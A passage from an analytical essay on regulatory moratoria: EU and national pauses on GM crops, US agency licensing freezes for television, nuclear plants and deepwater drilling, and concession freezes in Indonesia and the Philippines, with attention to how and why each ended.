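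Ending the pause still took much longer than expected. Trittin thought the new law would need at least 18 months, according to The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods*. The EU adopted it as a directive in March 2001, after 21 months, and it began to apply in October 2002. Meanwhile, the five countries had added rules on environmental liability to their demands, as BioWorld reported. In March 2003 ministers were still refusing approvals until the labelling and traceability rules were in force, according to Agence Europe's *Council is opposed to all further GMO approval* (2003). The EU adopted those rules in September 2003. They took effect in April 2004, and the EU adopted a liability law the same month.

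In May 2004 the Commission approved imports of Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. ("Bt" stands for *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium whose genes let a plant make a protein that kills certain insects.) Ministers had failed to agree on Bt11, so the Commission used its existing power to decide. The pause therefore ended without most governments agreeing to any approval.

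### The World Trade Organization's ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grow GM crops for export, had complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The European side denied that a moratorium existed. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had existed and had caused "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 product applications at issue, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel found the five governments' declaration especially persuasive evidence, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. It attributed the halt to those governments, the Commission or both, according to InforMEA.

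The panel ruled that the EU had taken too long to use its approval system, not that the system was too strict. A government can apparently demand a lot from importers under these trade rules, as long as it keeps deciding their applications. The panel also ruled against national bans in six member states because no proper risk assessment supported them.

The ruling came more than two years after approvals had resumed, so it cannot have ended the pause. The complaint may have helped, since the Commission approved Bt11 a year later, but the labelling rules took effect in the same year and could also explain the approval. The dates of the pause are also less certain than the ruling suggests. USTR gives the panel's period as June 1999 to August 2003, while the National Agricultural Law Center puts the start in October 1998, the date the complaining countries used. The August 2003 end date is only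 the date the WTO set up the panel.

### Licences to import and licences to grow

For each GM crop, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, now 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches it, an appeal committee votes under the same rule. If that vote also produces no qualified majority, the Commission may decide alone.

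This makes deadlock very likely. If countries with 40% of the population vote for a crop, countries with 35% vote against it and the rest abstain, neither side reaches 65%, because abstentions count toward neither. Governments have almost never reached the required majority for or against a GM crop, so in practice the Commission decides.

The EU usually approves GM crops for import. It had decided on 10 applications by September 2006 and was reviewing more than 30 others, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. By April 2015, companies could sell 58 GM plants in the EU as food or animal feed, including a few from before the pause, and the Commission has continued to approve more. European farmers feed their livestock large amounts of imported GM soy, so companies clearly use these licences.

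The Commission has approved one crop for cultivation since 2004, a potato that the German company BASF developed to make industrial starch. BASF stopped selling it in Europe in 2012, two years after the approval, and the EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had broken its own procedure. EU farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, a maize called MON 810, almost all of it in Spain. The EU approved it in April 1998, just before the pause.

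The Commission has also been cautious about another maize, 1507. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it. The opponents fell short of a qualified majority, so the Commission could have approved the maize, but it never did. There are therefore rules for cultivation and an authority to apply them, but no new licences in use, and one could reasonably call this a de facto pause that never ended.

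In 2015 the EU passed a law that lets each country ban cultivation on its own territory for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on other farms. Its supporters hoped that governments with this option would stop blocking crops for everyone else. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out within months, but the Commission has not approved any crop for cultivation since. It proposed a similar opt-out for imports, which the European Parliament rejected.

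The difference between the two kinds of licence probably reflects who would lose from a refusal. Europe doesn't grow enough soy for its animals, so livestock farmers would face higher costs without GM imports. Shoppers also rarely notice these imports, because meat, milk and eggs need no label if the animal ate GM feed. Refusing to license a new maize for European fields harms fewer people, and most of them can keep planting what they already grow.

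### New Zealand's pause ended on time

A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, advised New Zealand in July 2001 to keep its options open on genetic modification and proceed with caution. The government then put a two-year ban on most applications to release GM organisms, while laboratory research continued. It used the time to add a new kind of approval that lets the regulator attach conditions to a release.

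The Green Party wanted to extend the pause and made this a condition of supporting the Labour government after the 2002 election. Labour found another partner, and the pause expired in October 2003. Because the pause had an expiry date, people who wanted it to end only had to wait, as the bargaining model predicts.

Nobody has grown a GM crop commercially in New Zealand since the pause ended, though the regulator has approved a few other GM releases, such as a horse vaccine. RNZ's *Political parties negotiate controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (2026) described the country as having had "an effective 30-year ban" on gene technology outside the laboratory, a period that began well before the pause and continued after it. A government minister told the Otago Daily Times in *Getting up to speed with gene tech* that scientists were testing a New Zealand clover in Australia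 because the barriers to field trials at home were so high.

### Switzerland keeps renewing

In November 2005, 55% of Swiss voters supported a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially. The ban does not cover field trials or GM food and feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Parliament has since extended it to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now 2030.

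The reason for the Swiss pause has changed. In 2008 the government asked for three more years so that researchers could finish a national programme on GM plants "without political pressure", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm specific to GM plants, but also that the available crops would bring Swiss farmers little financial benefit. Parliament extended the pause anyway. The government then proposed allowing GM crops only in certain areas, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. Parliament rejected that proposal and kept the pause.

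Switzerland's latest extension concerned gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Parliament had told the government to propose rules for new breeding methods by mid-2024, according to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. The rules were not ready, and Swissinfo reported that letting the pause expire would have left a legal vacuum. A parliamentary committee wanted two more years, but the government persuaded it to ask for five, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. This fits the prediction that governments renew a pause more readily when ending it would leave no rules. However, the vacuum would have been only partial, because Swiss law already required a federal licence for GM crops.

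The Swiss case counts against another prediction. The government funded an inquiry into questions that scientists could answer, allowed field trials and received the results, but no licensing followed.

### India and an eggplant

Bt brinjal is an eggplant (brinjal in India) that makes its own insecticide. India's regulator, now called the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee, approved it in October 2009. On 9 February 2010, after seven public consultations, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, overruled the committee and refused to say how long the necessary studies would take, as Business Standard's *Jairam puts Bt brinjal on hold* reported.

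He told the Parliament of India that the pause would last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". This condition gave the public a veto but included no way to determine whether the public was satisfied. By 2013 his successor was describing the condition simply as scientific proof of safety (Parliament of India, *Moratorium on GM Crop*, 2013), but the pause continued.

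The studies have also been hard to carry out. In 2020 India's regulator allowed field trials of two new types of Bt brinjal in eight states. A farmers' organisation and other groups urged the governments to refuse, and the national government dropped the trials, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bowing to political pressure, India scraps plans to trial GM* (2021). Farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh have grown the original Bt brinjal since it was approved there in 2013, so evidence from actual use was available.

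Indian farmers have planted other GM crops without waiting for approval. The Tribune's *HTBt cotton* reports that a study for the seed industry estimated that unapproved GM cotton covered 24–30% of the country's cotton area in 2025–26. The Indian Express' *Unregulated use of GM* attributes this to the government blocking trials and approvals. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but officials have also investigated illegal planting since 2018. When this much illegal planting continues, a pause does not provide safety or give regulators much useful data.

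### Distrust or missing rules

The five governments said they made their 1999 declaration to get a tighter legal framework and "to restore public and market confidence". Legislators tightened the framework in about five years, but it is debatable whether they could ever have restored confidence.

On one reading, the real cause was distrust, which no rules could have cured. Switzerland provides good evidence for this. Its pause never covered GM food, yet Buhl reports in *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln* that the two largest supermarket chains, Coop and Migros, chose not to sell conventional GM products. Lieberman and Zito observe in *Contested Frames* that GM foods were still scarce in EU shops four years after the WTO ruling. A pause may also spread distrust. According to UNCTAD, the United States argued at the WTO that Europe's pause had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries.

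On the other reading, the pause let regulators and consumers catch up with the technology. The EU emerged with labels, a way to trace products and regular import approvals. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, has similarly defended his country's extensions, saying that "we only lose trust once on these issues", according to the campaign site Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*. Coop and Migros now belong to a group that wants Switzerland to allow gene-edited plants.

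It is hard to explain the import approvals by distrust alone, or the lack of cultivation approvals by missing rules alone. Timing also seems to have mattered. Spanish farmers kept growing the maize that the EU approved just before its pause, and Indian farmers kept growing the Bt cotton that their regulator approved in 2002. Growers of both crops would have objected to losing them, as Ciccone's argument about reforms would predict, but Bt brinjal never had growers in India.

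### Gene-edited plants

The EU has bypassed its deadlock by exempting some plants from the licensing system. Its new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, and most of it will apply from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Officials will check once whether the changes to a plant could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. If so, they will treat the plant much like any other. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make known insecticides cannot qualify.

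Governments had to agree on this rule only once, instead of voting on every plant. Plants with more extensive changes still need a licence under the GM rules, and countries can still ban growing them, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms.

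India exempted some gene-edited plants from its GM rules in 2022. The New Indian Express' *Supreme Court issues split verdict on GM mustard approval* reports that in July 2024 the court split over whether to allow a GM mustard but told the government to write a national policy on GM crops. India released two gene-edited rice varieties in May 2025. Amar Ujala's *जीएम फसलों से पारंपरिक किस्मों को नुकसान* (2026) reports that campaigners accuse officials of contempt of court for releasing the rice before that policy existed.

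Switzerland has drafted a law for plants that contain no genes from other species and offer some benefit to farmers or consumers. In February 2026, opponents of GM food submitted 137,000 signatures for an initiative that could force a national vote on requiring labels and a full risk assessment for every such plant, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*.

New Zealand's government wanted to pass its Gene Technology Bill by the end of 2025. Most of the 15,000 public submissions opposed it, and New Zealand First, one of the three governing parties, refused to support it without stronger protections for health and the environment. The bill had not had its second reading by May 2026. The coalition fell one seat short of a majority in the November election, according to dpa-AFX's *Wahl in Neuseeland macht Newcomerin zur Königsmacherin* (2026). Whether the bill passes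 now depends on who forms the next government.

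## Freezes by US licensing agencies

The pauses on GM crops depended on ministers and legislators as well as regulators. A pause should be easier to end when the agency that issues the licences can also write the missing rule. US federal agencies have been in that position at least four times.

| Activity | Start | Expected length | Actual length | Licensing resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New television stations | September 1948 | Months | 3 years 6 months | July 1952 |
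| Nuclear plants, environmental reviews | About January 1971 | None announced | 17 months | May 1972 |
| Deepwater drilling | May 2010 | 6 months | 4½ months in law, 9 in practice | February 2011 |
| Nuclear plants, waste storage | August 2012 | 2 years | 2 years 2 months | October 2014 |

All four freezes ended with workable rules, a much better record than the pauses on shale gas and GM crops. But these are famous cases, and the industries were already large when the agencies stopped issuing licences.

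### Television

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had only 12 television channels to assign after the Second World War. Stations on the same channel interfere with each other if they are too close together, and by 1948 it was clear that the FCC had been placing them too close. In May it proposed a new table of channels for each city. On 30 September it stopped processing applications, which held up 420 proposed stations, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. Just over a hundred stations that already had permission could carry on.

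Officials expected a short halt while engineers worked out how far apart stations on the same channel should be. But wider spacing meant fewer stations on each channel, so the 12 original channels, all in the VHF range, would not be enough for the country. The FCC therefore had to open a higher range of frequencies, known as UHF, and set engineering standards for it.

The FCC spent the first two years of the freeze largely on a dispute over which of three companies' colour systems to approve, and its first report, in September 1950, was about colour. The FCC also had to decide whether to reserve channels for educational stations, and to agree with Canada and Mexico on channels near the borders. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that San Diego lost one of its three VHF channels, the one reserved for education, to the agreement with Mexico.

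Early in 1951 the FCC's chairman, Wayne Coy, hoped to be granting licences before the freeze was three years old, unless mobilisation for the Korean War used up the materials needed to build stations (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1951). The FCC also considered letting UHF applications go ahead first, but dropped the idea in June because of legal and procedural objections (Television Digest, 1951). That month it had scheduled a hearing on whether it had the power to put a table of channels in its rules or to reserve channels for education.

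To save time, the FCC then replaced oral hearings on the channel table with written ones. The industry had let the agency choose the procedure with almost no restrictions, which Television Digest called nearly unheard of in such a competitive business.

The FCC ended the freeze with its *Sixth Report and Order*, released on 14 April 1952. The order assigned more than 2,000 channels to almost 1,300 communities and reserved 242 of the channels for education. The FCC issued the first new licences in July, and a federal appeals court upheld the table of channel assignments in 1954.

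### What the existing stations gained

Most cities with television had only one or two stations, and the freeze protected those stations from new competitors for three and a half years. In 1951 the FCC also let some of them temporarily broadcast at higher power. Commissioner Robert Jones objected: "After 3 years of freeze, the first to benefit are the existing stations." He also feared that the increases would prejudice the final decision on each station's maximum power.

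Television stations already on the air gained their biggest advantage from the sets people bought during the freeze. By 1952 Americans owned more than 17 million televisions that could receive only VHF. A new UHF station therefore had almost no audience until viewers bought converters, and applicants kept competing for the few remaining VHF channels. Many of the early UHF stations failed. In 1962, ten years after the freeze ended, Congress passed a law to make manufacturers include UHF in new sets. A shorter freeze would have left far fewer VHF-only sets in people's homes, so the delay made the new rules work less well.

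Economists have also used the freeze to study television's effects. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) estimates the effect on voting from differences in when television reached each area. Larger and richer cities tended to get stations first, but the war and the freeze added delays that had little to do with local conditions. Gentzkow found that television explained between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. People who got television read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics.

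Woojin Kim used the freeze to study television's effect on shopping. During the freeze, retail sales grew 3–4% more in counties with television than in counties without it, and cars accounted for a third of the difference, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Television gets you to spend money* (2022).

Neither study measures the profits of the protected stations, but they suggest that the freeze affected many people who had never applied for a licence. Car dealers in places without television probably lost sales, and voter turnout in those places may have stayed higher for a few years. It is hard to say whether the freeze left the country as a whole better or worse off.

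### Nuclear plants after Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed nuclear plants, would study radiation but would not independently review other harms, such as the effect of warm waste water on a river. On 23 July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that this refusal violated the Act, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Comm., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1971).

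Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, cites an AEC report that puts the halt in "major licensing actions" at 17 months, ending in May 1972. The halt must therefore have begun around the start of 1971, more than six months before this ruling, which people often blame for it. The AEC was already under strain by then. GAO's *Management Improvements Needed in the Review and Evaluation of Applications* describes a substantial rise in both the number of applications and the time each one took to review.

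Nobody declared this pause or said how long it would last. The AEC published new rules in September 1971, less than two months after the ruling, but it then had to apply them. The ruling also covered plants already under construction, so the AEC began 1972 with 60 environmental reviews to carry out. It had applications pending for 97 reactors and had not issued a construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year. Most of the delay after the ruling therefore came from the backlog, and figures on how long agencies take to write rules would not include that time.

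The AEC and engineering firms had predicted that the reviews would add two years to each new project. By 1973 the AEC had cut the average for construction permits to less than ten months, and the country had 199 nuclear plants in operation, under construction or on order.

The electricity companies avoided the worst effects of the halt because the AEC let most construction continue. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, the AEC allowed work on Calvert Cliffs itself to go on in November 1971 because stopping would be very expensive after so much had been spent, and continuing would do little environmental harm. In April 1972 a court refused to stop work on another plant during its review, calling the request premature (Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972)). Letting construction continue kept the cost of the pause down but must also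 have weakened the reviews, because a half-built plant is much harder to turn down.

### The nuclear halt of 2012 to 2014

The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stopped issuing licences because of a court ruling on nuclear waste. Its reactor licences relied on a general finding that used fuel could be stored safely until a permanent disposal site was available. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the latest version of this finding. The court said the NRC should examine what would happen if no disposal site were ever built, and look more closely at leaks and fires in used-fuel pools.

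Twenty-four groups asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing until it had done this. On 7 August the NRC agreed not to issue any licence that depended on the rejected finding, but told its staff to keep reviewing applications. At least 19 decisions were on hold, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *NRC Halts Nuclear Reactor Licensing Decisions* (2012). Nine of these were for combined licences to build and run new reactors, and eight were for renewals.

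In September 2012 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the staff until 5 September 2014 to finish a new rule. The NRC set up a separate directorate to write it, according to the agency's *Waste Confidence*. It released a draft after a year, held public meetings around the country, and approved the final rule on 26 August 2014, ten days early. The halt ended when the rule took effect that October.

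Few companies suffered much from the halt, because reactors whose owners had applied for renewal early enough could keep running on their old licences, and cheap natural gas had already made new reactors unattractive. The staff had kept working, so some applications were ready for a decision as soon as the halt ended. The Tennessee Valley Authority received an operating licence for its second reactor at Watts Bar in 2015 and started it up the next year. A federal appeals court upheld the storage rule in 2016.

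The opponents of nuclear power who had asked for the halt had filed objections about waste storage in individual licensing cases, and 22 were pending when the rule was finished. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered 20 of them dismissed because it had concluded that the effects of storage would not differ much from one site to another. The other two, about the Indian Point plant near New York City, could continue only if they raised issues that the rule did not cover.

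California's 50-year pause on new nuclear plants also began over waste disposal, but it cannot end until a permanent disposal method exists. To end its freeze, the NRC only had to analyse what would happen if no such method ever existed, which its staff could do at their desks.

### Deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a major oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, suspended most new drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months. This stopped work on 33 rigs, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an excerpt from the report of the national commission on the spill. Wells already producing oil could continue.

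Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the pause. He found that the companies would probably succeed in showing that a "blanket moratorium" on every company was arbitrary, as he recounted in a later ruling (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2010)). Drilling did not restart after his order, and on 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the order, partly because there was no sign that the companies were about to resume.

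Four days later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, issued a new pause with the same expiry date, 30 November. He defined it by the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth and supported it with more evidence. According to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), during the pause companies would have to show that they could respond to a spill, officials would look for better ways to contain a blowout (an uncontrolled release from a well), and investigators would collect evidence about the explosion. The department would also write interim safety rules.

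Salazar lifted the pause on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then, a new drilling safety rule was in force. The department had saved months by issuing it as an interim final rule, which let it take public comments afterwards. Each company's chief executive had to certify that the company was following the rules, and the company had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout (Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010)). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the decision premature because nobody yet knew what had caused the explosion (NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010)).

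Officials did not resume issuing deepwater permits for another four and a half months. Before the spill, they had taken about two weeks to process one. By February 2011, five applications in which the drilling contractor Ensco had a stake had been waiting four to nine months. The government blamed a staff shortage and the demands of the new rules, while Ensco said the delay was deliberate. Feldman found that officials had apparently not considered any applications of the kind the pause had covered. "Where there should be a queue, there is instead an untended pile," he wrote in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons*. He gave officials 30 days to decide on the five applications.

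This was a de facto pause in the strict sense, unlike the period after Alberta's pause, when the commission was still approving plants. In *Judge Feldman is Still Mad*, the law scholar Holly Doremus blamed the department for its own trouble. She argued that it should have kept the formal pause until it was ready to handle permits, because it could hardly tell a court that it was unready after announcing that it was ready.

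Eleven days after Feldman's order, the department's drilling regulator, BOEMRE, approved its first deepwater permit since the spill. It allowed Noble Energy to finish a well it had begun four days before the explosion. The permit was not one of Ensco's five, so the court order may not have prompted the approval. BOEMRE (2011) emphasised that Noble had arranged to use another company's capping stack, a device for sealing a well that is out of control. This suggests that part of the wait was for equipment that companies could not easily have shown they had in October. By 8 April, BOEMRE had approved operations at ten deepwater wells (BOEMRE, 2011).

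### Forecasts of job losses

In July 2010 the Interior Department expected the Gulf Coast to lose 23,000 jobs temporarily because of the six-month pause. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, forecast 19,536, according to *New Study* (2010), published by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. In September a group of federal agencies lowered the official estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010).

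The agencies surveyed drilling companies and found that most had kept their crews. Average employment on the rigs fell by about 2,000. In the five Louisiana parishes that depend most on offshore drilling, employment rose by 0.7% between April and July, about the same as in the rest of the country. By mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits because of the pause.

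These figures make the larger forecasts look too high, but they probably miss some of the damage, because the spill clean-up was creating jobs in the same parishes and self-employed people could not claim the benefits. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* pointed out that the new official estimate also relied heavily on the agencies' assumption that lost spending would have only 40–60% of its usual multiplier effect on the economy. Without that adjustment, the agencies would have estimated almost 20,000 lost jobs, close to Mason's figure.

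All the forecasts assumed a six-month pause, but deepwater permits took nine months to return. On the other hand, some of the losses would probably have happened without a pause, because companies would have drilled less after such a disaster. The agencies expected small businesses to suffer most. Officials presented their analysis at a Senate committee's third hearing, *Senate Hearing 111-1172*, after the committee had heard from dozens of small-business owners at the first two. Big drilling companies could move their equipment elsewhere, and Ensco sent one rig to French Guiana.

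### Why these freezes ended in licences

In each case the agency had expert staff and the legal power to write the rule itself, and companies were pressing it to finish. These conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because New York's environmental department also met them when it stopped issuing fracking permits, and that freeze ended in a ban after more than six years.

One difference is that New York had no large fracking industry to lose. By the time the federal agencies stopped issuing licences, millions of people watched television or would soon do so, and the country depended on its reactors and offshore oil, so a permanent ban was never likely in those cases. This may better explain how the freezes ended than anything the agencies did.

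The length of a freeze seems to depend more on the question the agency has to answer. A court had given the NRC a list of three gaps in its analysis, so the agency could tell when it had filled them. New York's health officials had to decide whether fracking was safe enough, and new research kept raising doubts. The drilling pause falls in between. Salazar lifted the pause before investigators had explained the explosion, but he had made it depend on whether companies could prevent and contain a blowout, which officials could check.

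This explanation fits the television freeze least well. The FCC had the staff and the power, hundreds of applicants were waiting, and the original question, about the distance between stations, was narrow. But the FCC kept adding questions and tried to settle nearly all of them before it licensed anyone. Each channel used in one city limits the choices in nearby cities, so the FCC could not easily finish one part of the table of channel assignments before the rest.

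The length of a freeze may also have depended on whether the companies it exempted wanted new permits. Oil companies could keep pumping and electricity companies could keep running their reactors, but many of them also wanted new permits, so they had reason to want the pause to end. Most television stations already had the licence they needed, and the applicants were their future competitors. The bargaining models predict a longer pause in that situation, and the television freeze was the longest of the four. However, there is little evidence that the stations prolonged the freeze, and the industry's willingness in 1951 to let the FCC choose its own procedure suggests they did not.

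## Freezes on logging and mining concessions

A concession is a government licence to log, plant or mine a particular area, often for decades. A freeze on new concessions may barely affect a company that already has one, whereas the oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico soon needed new drilling permits. Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of Congo each froze new concessions while they reformed how they grant them. Each could do this alone, unlike countries that want to stop mining on the deep seabed or in Antarctica.

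| Freeze | Start | Exit condition | End | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, primary forest and peatland | May 2011 | Fixed date, renewed three times | August 2019 | 8 years 3 months | Prohibition, with nine exemptions |
| Indonesia, oil palm | September 2018 | Fixed date | September 2021 | 3 years | Lapse |
| Philippines, mining | July 2012 | Revenue-sharing law | April 2021 | 8 years 9 months | Lapse, with the law passed in 2025 |
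| Congo, industrial logging | 2002 | Plan for future concessions | None | 24 years so far | Still frozen |

None of these freezes ended because the government had finished the reform.

### Indonesia makes its freeze permanent

In 2010 Norway pledged US$1 billion to help Indonesia reduce deforestation, and a two-year freeze on new concessions was central to the deal. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, wrote in *Indonesia's Ambitious Forest Moratorium Moves Forward* that the freeze was meant to improve land-use planning and permits.

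The agreement with Norway referred to all natural forest, according to a campaigner quoted by Antara, the Indonesian news agency. But the presidential instruction of May 2011, translated in CIFOR's *Indonesia releases presidential instructions for logging moratorium* (2011), covered only primary forest, which nobody has logged, and peatland, whose waterlogged soil stores a lot of carbon. It exempted projects the forestry minister had already approved in principle, extensions of existing licences, restoration work, and "vital" projects such as power plants, oil wells, rice fields and sugar plantations. Critics objected that exempt permits covered more than 3.5 million hectares, according to *Reconciling Oil Palm Expansion and Climate Change Mitigation in Kalimantan, Indonesia*. Only about a quarter of the frozen area gained new legal protection.

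The freeze had an expiry date, but the president could renew it without anyone else's consent. Under the bargaining models, a date should make little difference in that situation. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono renewed the freeze in 2013, and his successor, Joko Widodo, renewed it in 2015 and 2017.

In August 2019 Widodo replaced the freeze with a ban that has no end date. The number of exemptions rose from four to nine at the same time, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Gov’t Stops Issuance of New Permit for Primary Forests, Peatlands* (2019). They now include maize, soybeans, cassava, national defence and major infrastructure. Officials also revise the map of protected land every six months, so they can release an area without lifting the ban. By 2018 they had removed 4.5 million hectares from the map and granted permits on 1.6 million of them, according to Greenpeace's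 *One million hectares of forest burned inside forests moratorium area* (2019).

Widodo let a separate three-year freeze on new oil palm plantations expire in September 2021, and a de facto pause replaced it. The freeze was meant to give officials time to sort out problems with thousands of older permits. Widodo said he considered it permanent because of a 2020 law on business permits, and his environment minister said her office would not process new applications. But a legal expert quoted in Reuters' *What next after Indonesia ends freeze on palm permits?* said the law contained no such ban and required officials to process applications within five days.

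### How much forest the freeze saved

Researchers have studied Indonesia's forest freeze closely enough to estimate what it achieved while it lasted, but it is difficult to work out how much forest would have been cleared without it. Busch, Ferretti-Gallon and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Reductions in emissions from deforestation from Indonesia’s moratorium on new oil palm* by supposing that the freeze had started in 2000. Jonah Busch explained in Mongabay's *Indonesia’s moratorium not enough to achieve emissions reduction target* (2015) that records show where officials granted concessions before 2011, but nobody knows where they would have granted them afterwards.

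Busch and his team first estimated that a concession speeds up deforestation on a site by 17–127% for oil palm, 44–129% for timber plantations and only 3–11% for logging, which removes selected trees. They then subtracted the effect of the concessions that a freeze would have prevented, and found that Indonesia's emissions from deforestation in 2000–2010 would have been 2.8–7.2% lower, or 2.5–6.4% lower if some of the clearing had moved elsewhere.

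The effect is small mainly because the freeze left out most deforestation. The new concessions it would have covered caused only 15% of emissions. Existing concessions caused 21%, and 59% came from land outside both concessions and protected areas. People would also have cleared some of the forest in the new concessions even without a licence.

Busch then projected the results forward for the Center for Global Development, the think tank where he worked. He estimated that emissions in 2011–2015 would have been 1.0–2.7% higher without the freeze. This assumes that officials stopped issuing licences completely and ignores any rush for licences just before the freeze began. Busch expected the savings to build up over time, so a ten-year freeze would save about six times as much carbon as a four-year one.

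*Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) uses satellite data to measure what happened after 2011. The study divided Indonesia into 144-hectare squares and matched squares inside the frozen area with similar ones outside it. The frozen land was on average higher and more remote, and therefore less attractive to companies, so the matching accounted for roads, cities, slope, nearby concessions and earlier forest loss.

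Their preferred method also adjusts for differences in forest loss that existed before the freeze. In an invented example, each frozen square lost 2 hectares of forest after 2011 and each matching square lost 4, so a simple comparison would show that the freeze saved 2 hectares per square. But if the frozen squares had already lost 1 hectare less than the matching squares over an equal period before 2011, the method would attribute only 1 hectare of the savings to the freeze.

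By 2018 the freeze had saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of forest on dry land, or less than one hectare per square. The lower figure comes from the preferred method. There was no significant effect on peatland, and no sign that clearing had moved across the boundary.

Groom and colleagues left existing concessions out of their main comparison because companies there could legally carry on as before. Their estimate therefore applies only to land where a freeze on new licences could make a difference, and the effect across all the forest inside the boundary would be weaker. They also used the 2011 boundaries throughout, so clearing on land that officials later removed from the map counts against the freeze. The same should be true of clearing for exempt projects that began after 2011.

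The two studies used different methods, but both estimated the savings at roughly 1% or a little more of Indonesia's forest emissions. The savings should have been larger by 2018 if they had built up as Busch expected. Groom and colleagues think the effect was small most likely because clearing continued largely unchecked, and they cite weak enforcement and links between plantation companies and local politicians.

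Greenpeace concluded from a before-and-after comparison that the freeze had failed. Forest loss inside the frozen area rose from an average of 97,000 hectares a year in the seven years before the freeze to 137,000 in the seven years after. This increase does not contradict Groom and colleagues, who compared the area with similar forest elsewhere, because forest loss can rise during a freeze and still be lower than it would have been without one.

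Indonesia's freeze had a small effect, but the emissions it avoided up to 2018 were worth between US$339 million and $434 million at the $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway had agreed to pay. Norway had offered $56 million for the results of 2017. Indonesia ended its partnership with Norway in 2021, partly because the payment was late.

### A condition that only Congress could meet

In 2012 the Philippine president, Benigno Aquino III, barred new mineral agreements, the contracts under which companies mine there. According to Chambers' *Lifting of moratorium on mineral agreements*, the bar was to last until a law "rationalizing existing revenue sharing schemes and mechanisms" took effect. This law had to change how the state and the mining companies divided the proceeds. Only Congress could pass it, and Congress had no deadline.

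Congress came closest with a general tax law that doubled the excise tax on minerals from 2% to 4%. Aquino's successor, Rodrigo Duterte, gave this as one of his reasons for lifting the ban in April 2021. But the work was evidently unfinished, because the Philippine government's *Executive Order No. 130* (2021) also directed two departments to take steps to "rationalize existing revenue sharing schemes". The order also suggested that the government could bypass Congress by declaring more land a state mineral reservation, where mines already paid a 5% royalty.

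Officials hoped that 100 new projects would bring in 21 billion pesos a year and help the economy recover from the Covid-19 pandemic. Antonio La Viña, a former environment undersecretary, told PCIJ, a Philippine investigative journalism centre, that the environment department could not properly assess 100 agreements even in ten years. Antonio Carpio, a retired Supreme Court judge, called the 4% tax a "pittance". Jonas Leones, the undersecretary who defended the order, agreed that the new tax system would "have to come from Congress".

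Congress passed the law, Republic Act 12253, in 2025, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed it that September. It extends royalties to large metal mines outside the reservations and taxes windfall profits. If Duterte had kept the bar in place until the law was enacted, as originally required, it would have lasted 13 years.

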